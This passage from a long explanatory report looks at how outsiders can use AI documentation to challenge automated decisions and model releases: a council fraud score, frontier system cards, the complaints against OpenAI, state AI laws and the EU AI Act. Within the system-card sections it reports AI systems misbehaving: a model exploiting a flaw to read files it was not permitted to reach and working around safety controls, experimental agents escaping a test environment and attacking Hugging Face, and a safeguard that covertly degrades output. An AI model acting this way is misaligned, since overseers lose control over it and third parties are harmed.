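Precision depends on how someone decides which flagged claims were wrong. If the council counts as wrong every claim that a caseworker ended, it will record Linda Marsh's case as a success, so she should ask whether the 1,000 includes people who later won an appeal. Precision also can't prove that her own claim was correct, because one in five flagged claims was wrong.

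A breakdown by how often people are paid would help her more. Suppose that 600 of the flagged claimants had two four-weekly paydays in one month, and that only 12 of their claims, or 2 per cent, were wrong. If these claimants make mistakes about as often as everyone else, a flag on one of their claims is no evidence of a mistake. This would be strong evidence of a fault that affects many people. But the supplier would have to think to test for it, and someone who follows the usual advice to compare results by age, sex and race could easily overlook paydays.

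A councillor can challenge the threshold too. Suppose that raising it from 70 to 85 would have cut the number of flagged claims to 1,500, of which 600 were wrong. The council would then have wrongly flagged 900 people instead of 4,000, and Linda Marsh, with her score of 82, would not have been one of them. It would also have missed 1,400 wrong claims instead of 1,000. Whether sparing 3,100 people an investigation is worth missing another 400 wrong claims is a political question that can't be settled with statistics. Councillors can debate it if the supplier prints the results for both thresholds.

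## Can outsiders use a system card to challenge the release of a model?

Companies that build the most capable AI models set thresholds too. A developer might decide how much a model could help somebody make a biological weapon before it needs stronger safeguards. The company judges whether its own model has crossed the threshold and explains why in a system card. The public has no vote on these thresholds, whereas councillors can debate the threshold for a fraud score. Outsiders have found it hard to dispute the test results in system cards. They have had more success showing that a company broke its promises, although by then it had usually released the model.

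### Anthropic's cards

Anthropic published its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, the day it released the model. These documents have become long and varied. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published three weeks earlier, runs to more than 210 pages. After a four-page summary and a short introduction, it covers dangerous capabilities, cyberattacks, harmful requests, and the model's safety when it acts as an agent, as well as the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), possible welfare, and general abilities.

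Anthropic's system card has nearly 50 pages on alignment and 40 on general abilities, but 13 in total on child safety, mental health and bias, which many lay readers would probably look for first. In the introduction, Anthropic tells readers to use its support page if they want to contact the company.

The summaries include unfavorable findings. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards it adds for customers, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that an outside tester had seen Mythos 5.1 exploit a security flaw to read files it wasn't supposed to reach. A reader with no training can understand these findings and be alarmed by them. But Anthropic had already considered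 them when it decided to release the models, so an objector would have to explain why that decision was wrong.

To do that, she would need to know which of the company's claims she could check.

| Anthropic's claim | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 matches or beats Fable 5.1 on many tests | Partly, by running the public tests on both |
| Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a serious way around the safeguards) in Opus 5.5 | Anyone can look for one, but not finding it proves little |
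| Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests least often | Not directly, because customers get a version with more safeguards |
| Mythos 5.1 worked around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses | No, because Anthropic holds the records |
| AI has not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of Anthropic's development | No, because the measures are internal |

The easiest claims to check are mostly about how well the model performs, but outsiders largely have to trust the company on the claims that matter most to someone who thinks the model is unsafe.

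A company can also be honestly mistaken. In its card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic wrote that the only questions it had trained the model on from ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning test, were the public training questions. It had also trained on the public test questions, and it corrected the card in November 2025. The reported scores came from a different set of questions, so they did not depend on the mistake. But a reader of the original card could not have spotted the mistake.

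Outside testing helps less than a quick reader might suppose. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had ten business days of access to Opus 5.5 and used five tasks to study whether the model would greatly speed up AI research. It worked without pay and drafted its own summary, which Anthropic could edit before METR approved the final text. METR states that it did not aim to verify Anthropic's compliance with any particular threshold and did not assess the model's alignment. In its own summary, Anthropic says only that external testing was consistent with its conclusion about AI research, which is accurate but a much narrower endorsement than a general pass.

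### OpenAI's and Google's reports

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers similar topics with different emphases. It has sections on health advice and on users under 18, and 27 pages on monitorability, meaning how well people can detect what a model is doing, partly by reading its written reasoning. It also includes evaluations by two outside testers, Britain's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research.

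Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews most major system cards in his newsletter, finds Anthropic's the most detailed. In *GPT 5.5*, he called an earlier OpenAI card "stingy" by comparison. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, he complained that Google's brief report on Gemini 3 Pro named tests without giving their results. He also found several such omissions in Anthropic's 150-page card for Opus 4.5. Kawakami and colleagues' interviewees suspected that Meta had chosen what to disclose in its system card, and readers of any of these documents have reason to suspect the same of its developer.

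The Foundation Model Transparency Index is meant to measure such differences. Researchers score each company on 100 aspects of what it makes public, including how it builds its model, how the model works and how people use it. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* says transparency matters partly because it helps consumers seek redress for harm.

In the latest edition, from December 2025, 13 companies scored an average of 40 out of 100, significantly lower than the year before, according to Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025). xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Stanford HAI reports that they disclosed nothing about their training data, the risks of their models or what they did to reduce those risks. All 13 companies disclosed little or nothing about how their models affect society and the environment.

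Five large developers that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, ranked in the middle of *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which suggests that such companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little incentive to be highly transparent. Companies that sell only to other businesses were much more transparent, especially about how they build their models. This may be because business customers are better placed than the public to insist on answers.

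These scores are already dated. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) covers Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and their developers have all since released much newer models. The Index also gives points for disclosure in general, so a company could raise its score by describing its training data more fully without giving an outsider any new reason to object to a release. A very low score is more informative, because nobody can catch a company contradicting itself if it has published nothing.

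### The letter about Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025. Two weeks later, Fortune (2025) reported that the company had not published a system card or model card for it. This apparently broke promises Google had made at the White House in 2023 and in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which it signed at a 2024 summit co-hosted by Britain and South Korea.

Google published a short model card 22 days after the release and a longer document on 28 April (Howays, 2025). By then the public had been using the model for about a month.

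On 29 August, the campaign group PauseAI published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, head of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. PauseAI's members had emailed their MPs asking them to sign. News reports counted 60 parliamentarians among the signatories, and PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63, from more than ten parties. They included the former defence secretary Des Browne and the digital-rights campaigner Beeban Kidron.

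The signatories could rely on a public commitment, a release date and the dates on which the documents appeared, without needing to understand any test results. MLex's *Google DeepMind accused of breaking AI safety commitments by UK lawmakers* (2025) reports that the letter asked Google DeepMind to clarify what it had committed to on deployment and on working with government testers, and to publish a timetable for future safety reports.

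Google was not legally required to do either, and PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* acknowledges that the commitments were voluntary. Google did publish a report on its safety tests when it released Gemini 3 Pro later that year, but this was the report that Mowshowitz criticised for leaving out results. A developer can therefore answer a complaint about a missing document by publishing one with little detail.

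### The complaints against OpenAI

In California, a company's promises about safety can now have legal force. The state's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect at the start of 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework, whose content is largely up to them, and then follow it. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog that has twice accused OpenAI of breaking its own rules: "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are."

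The Midas Project's February 2026 complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's model for writing software. The Midas Project compared OpenAI's safety framework with the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, the report OpenAI published alongside the model. In the framework, OpenAI had promised safeguards to prevent models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. In the system card, OpenAI treated a model as high-risk in cybersecurity for the first time. The Midas Project could not find evidence that OpenAI had put the promised safeguards in place before the release.

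OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. But it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026), and pointed to a clarification in the report on GPT-5.3-Codex, under which the extra safeguards were required in fewer circumstances. This is a rather weak defence, because OpenAI published the clarification in the same document that announced the release, so outsiders had no chance to object to the narrower meaning beforehand.

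The model's high-risk status was also somewhat uncertain. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a post that the model was the first to reach "high" for cybersecurity. In the card, however, OpenAI explained that it lacked definitive evidence and was treating the model as high-risk as a precaution. A campaigner who relied only on Altman's post would have overstated the evidence.

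The September complaint was simpler. In May 2026, OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53. In it, OpenAI promised to assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For each risk, OpenAI would place the model in one of three tiers with different safeguards.

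The Midas Project looked for the tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, and none of them included any. A non-expert could have found this by searching the cards for the word "tier".

OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" it had complied. It said that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its safety work, and that the newer document explained how this work met particular legal requirements. OpenAI had assessed Astra under the older framework and given it the highest rating for cybersecurity, but the Midas Project pointed out that this framework does not cover loss of control.

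The lack of a tier in the Astra card was awkward because in July, OpenAI's experimental models had escaped from a test environment and attacked the model-sharing website Hugging Face. Still, the card has about 50 pages on alignment and monitorability, which bear directly on whether people could lose control of the model. OpenAI could argue that it had done the work and left out only the tier. The Midas Project could answer that OpenAI had tied its safeguards to the tier, so without one, outsiders can't tell which safeguards it must apply.

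### Promises and test scores

These disputes suggest that a dated promise and a dated report give lay readers grounds for objection that test scores don't provide. By contrast, Anthropic's November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2 describes an exercise in which teams used the model to work on difficult biological problems. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same reports without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

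A reader can see that the newer model is more helpful but can't tell whether it is too helpful. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026), an experienced reader, agreed that the model had not reached Anthropic's higher biological threshold but wanted to know what result would have shown otherwise. If Anthropic had written in advance that it would apply stricter safeguards if the figure passed 12 working days, anyone could have objected when it reached 15.

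Even with a numerical threshold, someone still has to decide how cautious to be when the estimates are uncertain. Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's decision that the same model had not crossed a threshold for speeding up AI research. In the Opus 5.5 card, the company had discussed whether AI was doubling the pace of its development. METR then estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research about 1.9 times, just short of doubling, and possibly as much as three times.

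A clear definition can support a challenge as well as a number can. After the attack on Hugging Face, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI, compared reports of the incident with OpenAI's published definition of a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. It looked to him as if the models had met it, and Johnston told Fortune (2026) that "a plain reading" supported the same conclusion. The classification mattered because OpenAI's framework called for safeguards before development of such a model could continue.

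In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra Critical, a rating it had never given a model before. This suggests that Calvin's question was serious, though it doesn't prove that the models involved in July had qualified for the same rating. OpenAI introduced Astra on 3 September with stronger safeguards, so even the highest rating placed conditions on release rather than preventing it.

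Small changes in wording can make a promise much harder to enforce. In its card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic initially described an earlier commitment as applying to "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5. A few days later it corrected this to "all future frontier models", the phrase it had originally used, and listed the change in a dated changelog. Without the word "frontier", the commitment would also cover capable models that the company doesn't consider frontier. Someone who had saved only the first version could have held Anthropic to a promise it hadn't made.

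The changelog also records the closest thing to a successful objection. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its system card described safeguards that would make the model less useful for building rival AI models. Unlike the other safeguards, these would "not be visible to the user". Within hours, a reader quoted the passage on the technology forum Hacker News. Two days after the release, Anthropic revised the card to describe a different safeguard, which passes such requests to an Opus model, and added that this safeguard was no longer different in kind from the others.

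The change came after readers objected, but that doesn't prove their objections caused it, and those most affected were software developers who could easily make themselves heard. Still, the passage was easier to object to than any benchmark score in the card, because it was in plain English and anyone could see what was wrong with a tool that secretly does worse work.

Relying on promises is weak mainly because the company writes them, so a developer that promises little is harder to catch breaking its word than one that makes detailed commitments. A broken promise also doesn't prove that a model is dangerous. If OpenAI had printed four tiers in the Astra card, the Midas Project would have had no grounds for its September complaint, but the model would have been no safer. Outsiders could, however, have disputed the tiers themselves.

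### Do detailed cards help the public through experts?

A developer could reasonably reply that it never expected ordinary people to read 210 pages, because specialists read the card and tell everyone else what matters. The complaints against OpenAI worked roughly this way. The Midas Project compared the documents, Fortune reported the result, and readers learned about the missing tiers without opening a system card.

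In his review of the Mythos 5.2 card, Mowshowitz accepts Anthropic's judgment on biological weapons, tentatively accepts its estimate of misalignment risk, and rejects its judgment on AI research. The review is more useful to a legislator than the card itself because it shows which of the company's judgments to challenge. A shorter card written for the public might have left out the details he needed to reach these conclusions.

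But even the specialists can't read everything with equal care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, writes that many items have to be in a system card "in case something goes wrong" but look exactly as one would expect, and that he tried to skip them. This is sensible for a reviewer who has another card to read every few weeks, but an unwelcome fact could escape notice in a section that usually contains nothing new.

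The specialists also depend on the developer for most of their evidence. They can explain published facts to the public and sometimes notice when one is missing, but unlike the lawyers in Idaho, they can't demand internal records or question anyone under oath. If Mowshowitz asks which number would have triggered a threshold, Anthropic doesn't have to tell him.

### The state laws

Laws can provide a way to pursue some of these objections. Under SB 53, a developer that breaks its own framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The Act also prohibits misleading statements about compliance. Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty. The Midas Project can publish its findings and ask him to act, but it can't sue OpenAI under SB 53.

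New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines will be up to $1 million for a first violation.

Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor with access to internal records could check claims that readers of a system card cannot, such as those about how often a model works around its safety controls. How much this helps outsiders will depend on what the auditors examine and how much of it they publish.

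In August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Three months later, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General, 2026, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*).

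Like the Midas Project, California Attorney General Bonta compares what OpenAI said with what it did. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it kept its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, then ignored or missed signs over several weeks that its agents had escaped. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. On the first page, the state cites its unfair competition and nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53 and were not written for AI.

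Bonta can ask a judge to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models, which none of the other challengers could do. He also has evidence of what happened after the company gave its assurances. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, so that evidence did not start with someone carefully reading a system card.

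## What must be written down under the EU AI Act, and who may read it?

The AI Act prescribes the contents of several documents about the systems that score job applicants, borrowers and benefit claimants, whereas a company largely decides for itself what to put in a system card. Regulators get the most detailed documents. An affected person gets a short notice, a right to ask for an explanation, and access to a public database, which may prove more useful than the other two. Most of the rules will not apply until December 2027, and for some systems already in use they could start years later.

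The strictest rules cover high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it has a sensitive use listed in the Act's Annex III, or because it affects the safety of a regulated product. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives scoring exams, sorting CVs and rating borrowers as examples of sensitive uses, and robot-assisted surgery as an example of AI in a product.

### The documents

The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is a marked-up copy of the Act as it now stands. The Act provides for these documents:

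| Document | Contents | Who produces it | Who may read it | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 11, Annex IV) | How the provider designed, trained and tested the system | Provider | National authorities and notified bodies | December 2027 |
| Instructions for use (13) | Purpose, accuracy, known risks, human oversight | Provider | Deployer and, for most Annex III uses, the public | December 2027 |
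| Logs (12, 19, 26) | An automatic record of events | Provider and deployer keep them | Provider, deployer and authorities | December 2027 |
| Notice to workers (26) | That their employer will use a high-risk system | Employer | Workers and their representatives | December 2027 |
| Notice to affected people (26) | That a high-risk system plays a part in decisions about them | Deployer | Affected person | December 2027 |
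| Fundamental-rights impact assessment (27) | Groups at risk, human oversight, complaints | Public bodies and some private deployers | Market surveillance authority; the public may see a summary | December 2027 |
| Database entry (49, 71, Annex VIII) | Purpose, inputs, basic logic, summaries of assessments | Provider, and public bodies that use the system | The public, with exceptions | August 2026, on paper |
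| Model documentation (53) | How a company trained and tested a general-purpose model | The model's provider | Authorities on request; businesses that build on the model get their own version | August 2025 |
| Training-data summary (53) | The content used to train a general-purpose model | The model's provider | The public | August 2025 |

December 2027 is the date for the uses in Annex III. For AI in regulated products, the high-risk duties start in August 2028.

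The lawyers in Idaho would most have wanted the technical documentation. Annex IV requires the provider to describe the system's main design choices and assumptions, where the training data came from, how the provider cleaned it, how accurate the system is for particular groups, and what unintended harm it might cause. The file must also include dated and signed test reports. Such a file should show from the start how few usable records a tool like Idaho's was based on. But the amended Article 11, in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), mentions only national authorities and notified bodies as readers of the file.

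Smaller companies can provide the same information on a simplified form. The amendment extended this option to companies with fewer than 750 employees and a turnover of up to €150 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. A business that sells fraud scores to councils could easily be that small, so the quality of its file will depend partly on how much detail the form requires.

The instructions for use resemble a model card, but the provider must write them. Article 26 also requires deployers to follow them, as Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows. A council that ignored a supplier's warning against stopping payments because of a flag alone would therefore probably be breaking the law, whereas ignoring the same warning in an ordinary model card might have no legal consequences.

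The instructions must state how accurate the system is, but the Act doesn't prescribe a measure for every system. The supplier in the earlier example could report its 95 per cent accuracy and leave out how many of its flags were wrong. The supplier has to give results for particular groups only "when appropriate".

Logs could be the best evidence of what a system did in one case, but the Act has few rules about what they must record. They must help people identify risks and monitor the system, but the Act lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those contents include the input data that led to a match. A benefits system's log might show that it scored a claim on a certain day without showing the income it used. Deployers have to keep logs for only six months unless another law requires longer, according to Secure Privacy's *EU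 AI Act Article 26 deployer obligations*. An appeal can easily take longer, so it helps to ask for the log early.

Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. A union can therefore object before the system harms anyone. The Act doesn't require a council to inform tenants' groups in the same way.

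The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Companies that released a model before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The public can read only one of the Article 53 documents in the table, the training-data summary. A newspaper might learn from the summary that a company had trained a model on the newspaper's articles, but a claimant could not learn from it how a council's fraud score works. Article 53 doesn't require a company to publish any test results, so a voluntary system card is much more informative about safety.

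### A postponement six days before the deadline

The high-risk rules were due to apply to Annex III uses from 2 August 2026. In June, the European Parliament approved a postponement by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). The postponement took effect on 27 July. The main reasons given in the Official Journal of the European Union are that the technical standards and the national enforcement authorities were both late. Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and argues that the EU only gained more time.

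The postponement covers the three sections of the Act on the classification of high-risk systems, the requirements for those systems, and the duties of providers and deployers. The duty to register systems in the public database is in another section, so it formally began in August 2026.

The European Commission's database of high-risk AI systems probably can't work properly yet. Providers have to register high-risk systems in it, but the article that defines those systems is among those the EU postponed. Public bodies have to enter a summary of their impact assessments, but they don't have to carry out the assessments until December 2027. In August 2026 the database still carried the label "POC", presumably for "proof of concept".

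The amendment also removed some information from the database. A provider may decide that its system isn't high-risk even though Annex III lists its use, for example because the system performs only a minor preparatory task. The provider must still register the system and state which exemption it relies on. The original rules, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex II*, also required it to summarise its reasons and list the countries where the system was available. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* page shows that the EU has deleted both requirements.

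The list of countries is a small loss, but the reasons matter because a campaigner would need them to argue that a provider had wrongly exempted itself from nearly all the other duties. The provider must still write down its full assessment, but only national authorities can ask to see it. The EU justifies this on the grounds that these systems pose no significant risk, which is what a campaigner might want to dispute.

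### Can anyone use the right to an explanation yet?

The amendment did not postpone Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, or Article 85, which lets them complain to an authority. Under the Act's timetable, both have applied since 2 August 2026. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* likewise concludes that duties the amendment doesn't specifically address keep their original dates.

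But Article 86 covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027. A deployer could therefore argue that no system is high-risk yet. An affected person could respond that Article 86 refers directly to Annex III, which anyone can already read. She could add that the EU postponed the high-risk duties because standards and authorities weren't ready, and that a council doesn't need either one to explain its own decision.

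Her argument is reasonable, but the rule for older systems makes it harder to win. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market before the new rules start only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, that limit also covers Article 86, so a bank could keep using an unchanged credit model indefinitely without owing anyone an explanation under the Act. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design doesn't change.

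The Official Journal of the European Union describes this rule as a grace period that lets providers keep selling an existing product without extra requirements or certification. That suggests lawmakers were thinking about product approval rather than people who ask for reasons. A court would have to settle the question. Until then, an affected person would do better to rely on data-protection rights where they apply and cite Article 86 as a second ground.

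She may not know that she has anything to ask about, because the duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them only starts in December 2027.

### Linda Marsh in Ireland

Suppose Linda Marsh lived in an Irish town whose council scored her housing claim with the same system, and that all the Act's rules applied. The system would probably be high-risk, because Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke essential benefits. The exemption for preparatory tasks would probably not apply, even if the supplier argued that the score only helps caseworkers choose which claims to check. That exemption excludes systems that profile individuals, and it is hard to describe a personal fraud score as anything but profiling.

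Linda Marsh would first receive a notice. The Act requires deployers to inform people that they are "subject to the use of the high-risk AI system" (quoted by activeMind.legal). One sentence in the council's letter might be enough. Under the Act's preamble, the deployer should also mention the right to an explanation, but the article doesn't require the council to give her the score, the reason for it or a phone number.

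She could then ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A helpful council would tell her that the score led a caseworker to check her claim, and that the caseworker ended her benefit because her October income was twice what she had declared, so she would see the mistake at once. A less helpful council might write only that software had helped it prioritise claims and that it had based its decision on her income. That reply also describes the system's role and the main element of the decision, and it isn't clear that it would break the law.

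BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, argues for a demanding interpretation in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). Relying partly on the ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, it wants explanations to cover the specific data a system used and how that data led to the result. It also wants deployers to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons quickly if they refuse to explain one. These are proposals for official guidelines, so the council would not have to follow them unless the Commission or a court agreed.

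BEUC goes further and says an explanation should let people recognise breaches of the Act, such as biased data or inadequate testing. This is too much to expect of a letter about one decision. Linda Marsh could tell from her letter that the figure for her income was wrong, but not whether the supplier had tested the system properly.

Article 86 also does not apply where another EU law already provides the same right. An article published by AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 therefore "lingers in the shadow" of the equivalent right in data-protection law. Article 86 may matter more to Linda Marsh than that implies, because a caseworker ended her benefit and the data-protection right applies only to automated decisions.

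The public database would also help her. As a public body, the council would have to register its use of the system there, with a summary of its impact assessment and a link to the supplier's entry. That entry would contain a short description of the data the system uses and how it works, along with the complete instructions for use, which the supplier wrote for the council. She or her adviser could read what the supplier said about accuracy and known risks, and check whether the council had followed the instructions.

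| What she wants to know | Where the answer should be | Can she see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Did a system play a part? | The council's notice | Yes |
| Why did the council end her benefit? | The explanation under Article 86 | Yes, if she asks |
| What income did the system use for October? | The council's file on her | Yes, through a data-protection request |
| How accurate is the score? | The supplier's instructions | Yes, in the database |
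| Did the council consider this kind of mistake? | The impact assessment | Only a summary |
| Did the supplier test the system on people paid every four weeks? | The technical documentation | No |

The last answer would matter most to other tenants. If the supplier had never tested for this mistake, the system could be making it in every town that had bought it. The council may not know about the testing either, because the supplier doesn't have to give customers the technical documentation. Authorities can read the documentation, but they have no particular reason to check whether it mentions paydays.

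Other people would find less in the database. According to the European Commission's *Article 49* page, only public bodies and those acting for them must register their use of a system. A rejected loan applicant could look up credit-scoring products but might not find out which one the bank used. Systems for police, migration, asylum and border control go in a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open. That section also omits the systems' inputs, their logic and a summary of the impact assessment. The database would therefore be of no use to an asylum seeker, who may have far more to lose than Linda Marsh.

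### Asking an authority to look

Any person or organisation with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, according to the law firm Steptoe's *What are the rights provided by the EU AI Act*. Linda Marsh could complain, and so could a tenants' group or a councillor whose own benefits weren't affected. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work, but the Act doesn't require it to rule on her case, and the authority can't restore her benefit. For that, she would still have to appeal against the council's decision.

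She might also struggle to find the right office. When the Future of Privacy Forum reviewed the official list in the summer of 2026, only five countries, including Ireland, had fully notified the Commission of their contact points. Three more were awaiting final national decisions.

Supervision would also be split if the supplier had built the system on its own general-purpose model. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, would supervise the supplier, while Irish authorities would supervise the council. An Irish authority that suspected the supplier could ask the AI Office to act. The office would have up to four months to tell the authority whether it would do so, but it would not have to tell Linda Marsh.

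The amendment lets the AI Office inspect premises, copy records, question staff and order a company to preserve documents in such cases. The company can see the office's file, with some exceptions, before the office finds against it. The new articles give the complainant no similar access, although the office must publish the main content of its final decisions.

Article 77 may be a better route to the technical documentation. It allows public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as those that enforce equality law, to obtain any document they need that a company or deployer keeps under the Act. If most of the town's tenants on four-weekly pay were women, an equality body could investigate whether the fraud score discriminated by sex and ask for the documentation. If that didn't settle the matter, it could ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test of the system, which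 is the kind of testing that Stewart wants affected people to be able to demand.

Under the amendment, the equality body asks the market surveillance authority for the documents, and the authority must obtain them from the provider or deployer if necessary. This adds a step, but the equality body keeps any power it already had under other laws to ask the company directly. The documents it receives must also be in accessible language and a machine-readable format, which is more than the Act guarantees Linda Marsh.

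The equality body generally couldn't pass the file on to her, because Article 78 requires everyone who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code, as well as ongoing investigations and national security. She could give it her letter and payslips, but she might never learn what it found.

### Regulators and affected people

Schmude, Yurrita and their colleagues interviewed 14 experts from European universities and public institutions, whom they recruited mostly through their own networks and by recommendation. The interviews are useful here because several of the experts had inside knowledge of how the EU developed its rules. The experts sorted 40 cards, each with a way of explaining or contesting a decision. They then considered the fraud-detection algorithm of France's family-benefits agency, first from the perspective of a claimant it had flagged and then from that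 of the agency.

When sorting the cards, the experts often put everything about explanation in one group but split contestation into many, such as appeals, corrections, audits and court cases. Some had never come across the term "contestability". This may help explain why the Act has quite specific rules about documents but little about how somebody can use them to get a decision changed.

The experts also distinguished explaining how a system works from justifying what it did. One pointed out that explaining how a system works doesn't show that a decision is "correct, accurate, and legit". Yurrita's participants also wanted a justification when they asked which rule they had broken. An explanation under Article 86 could provide one, since it must cover the main elements of the decision, but a deployer might concentrate on explaining the software.

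The experts thought explanations and appeals would achieve little if an institution had designed a system to punish people, if it mainly investigated vulnerable groups, or if people couldn't find a way to object without help. No document under the Act would solve the first two problems, though an honest impact assessment might expose them.

Members of the group that advised the Commission on trustworthy AI admitted that they had asked for more than was technically possible. One said, "We put as principle something that wasn't really possible 100%". Others feared that organisations would comply with the wording of the Act but forget that it was supposed to empower people.

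Schmude and colleagues recommend combining oversight by regulators with more direct control by the people affected, especially outside the courts. The Act does much more for regulators than for affected people. Their recommendation is plausible, but the study can't show how well direct control would work, because the experts only imagined being claimants. One expert also predicted that appeals would overwhelm the institutions that handled them properly.

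### Should the files be public?

One argument for keeping the files confidential is that engineers may write less about a system's weaknesses if they expect a hostile lawyer to read the file, and then the regulator learns less too. Fear of liability makes companies selective in public documents, and it could have the same effect here. The argument is weaker for a file that the law requires. Annex IV obliges providers to describe foreseeable harms, and they risk a fine for giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. But a company can satisfy a legal requirement with vague sentences, which fines deter less effectively than lies.

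Trade secrets are a good reason to withhold source code, and perhaps the exact formula, but a poor reason to withhold the number of people a system wrongly flagged. A competitor couldn't copy a fraud score just by learning that its supplier had never tested it on people with two paydays in one month. The Houston teachers won even though the judge didn't order the company to reveal its software.

Security is a stronger reason for withholding information about some kinds of system. If the council published the exact weights and threshold, a tenant who was hiding income could adjust her claim to stay below 70. The experts also worried about people gaming systems. Error rates and known weaknesses are usually safer to publish, but a supplier that announced its system couldn't detect undeclared cash wages would be telling people how to cheat.

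But a regulator can't investigate a fault that nobody has pointed out. Linda Marsh knows when she gets paid, but she can't read the test reports, and the officials who can read them have never heard of her. In Houston and Idaho, people with a grievance and a lawyer exposed the faults. BEUC argues that a right to complain is ineffective without information that people can act on. Wider access would bring some mistaken complaints, but officials could answer many of them by pointing to a page in the file.

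It would make sense to publish test results, known limits and which groups the provider tested the system on, and to keep code, detection rules and personal data for authorities and courts. The Act already does part of this by putting the instructions for use in the database. Its biggest weakness is that the instructions contain what the provider tells its customer, while the evidence behind them stays in the technical documentation, so a reader can check whether the council followed the instructions but not whether they were true.

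*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that the Act sets only a minimum for public bodies, so member states can demand more scrutiny before a system goes into use. If so, Ireland could probably require councils to publish the whole impact assessment, and Linda Marsh could see whether anyone had thought about paydays. Ireland would have less freedom to demand more from the supplier because, according to the article, providers have the same duties throughout the EU.

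## What do freedom-of-information requests show about the documents people need?

Freedom-of-information laws let anyone ask a public body for records it hasn't published. If Linda Marsh's council won't say how it tested its fraud score, she or an adviser can request those records. Each request is some evidence that somebody wanted a document and couldn't get it more easily, and governments receive enough requests to show a pattern. In the United States, most requesters ask for records about themselves, often because they need them to fight a decision.

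Requests are an imperfect guide to what people need, because people request only documents they suspect exist. A tenant who has never heard of the fraud score won't request its error rate, even if it would be useful to her.

### Who asks

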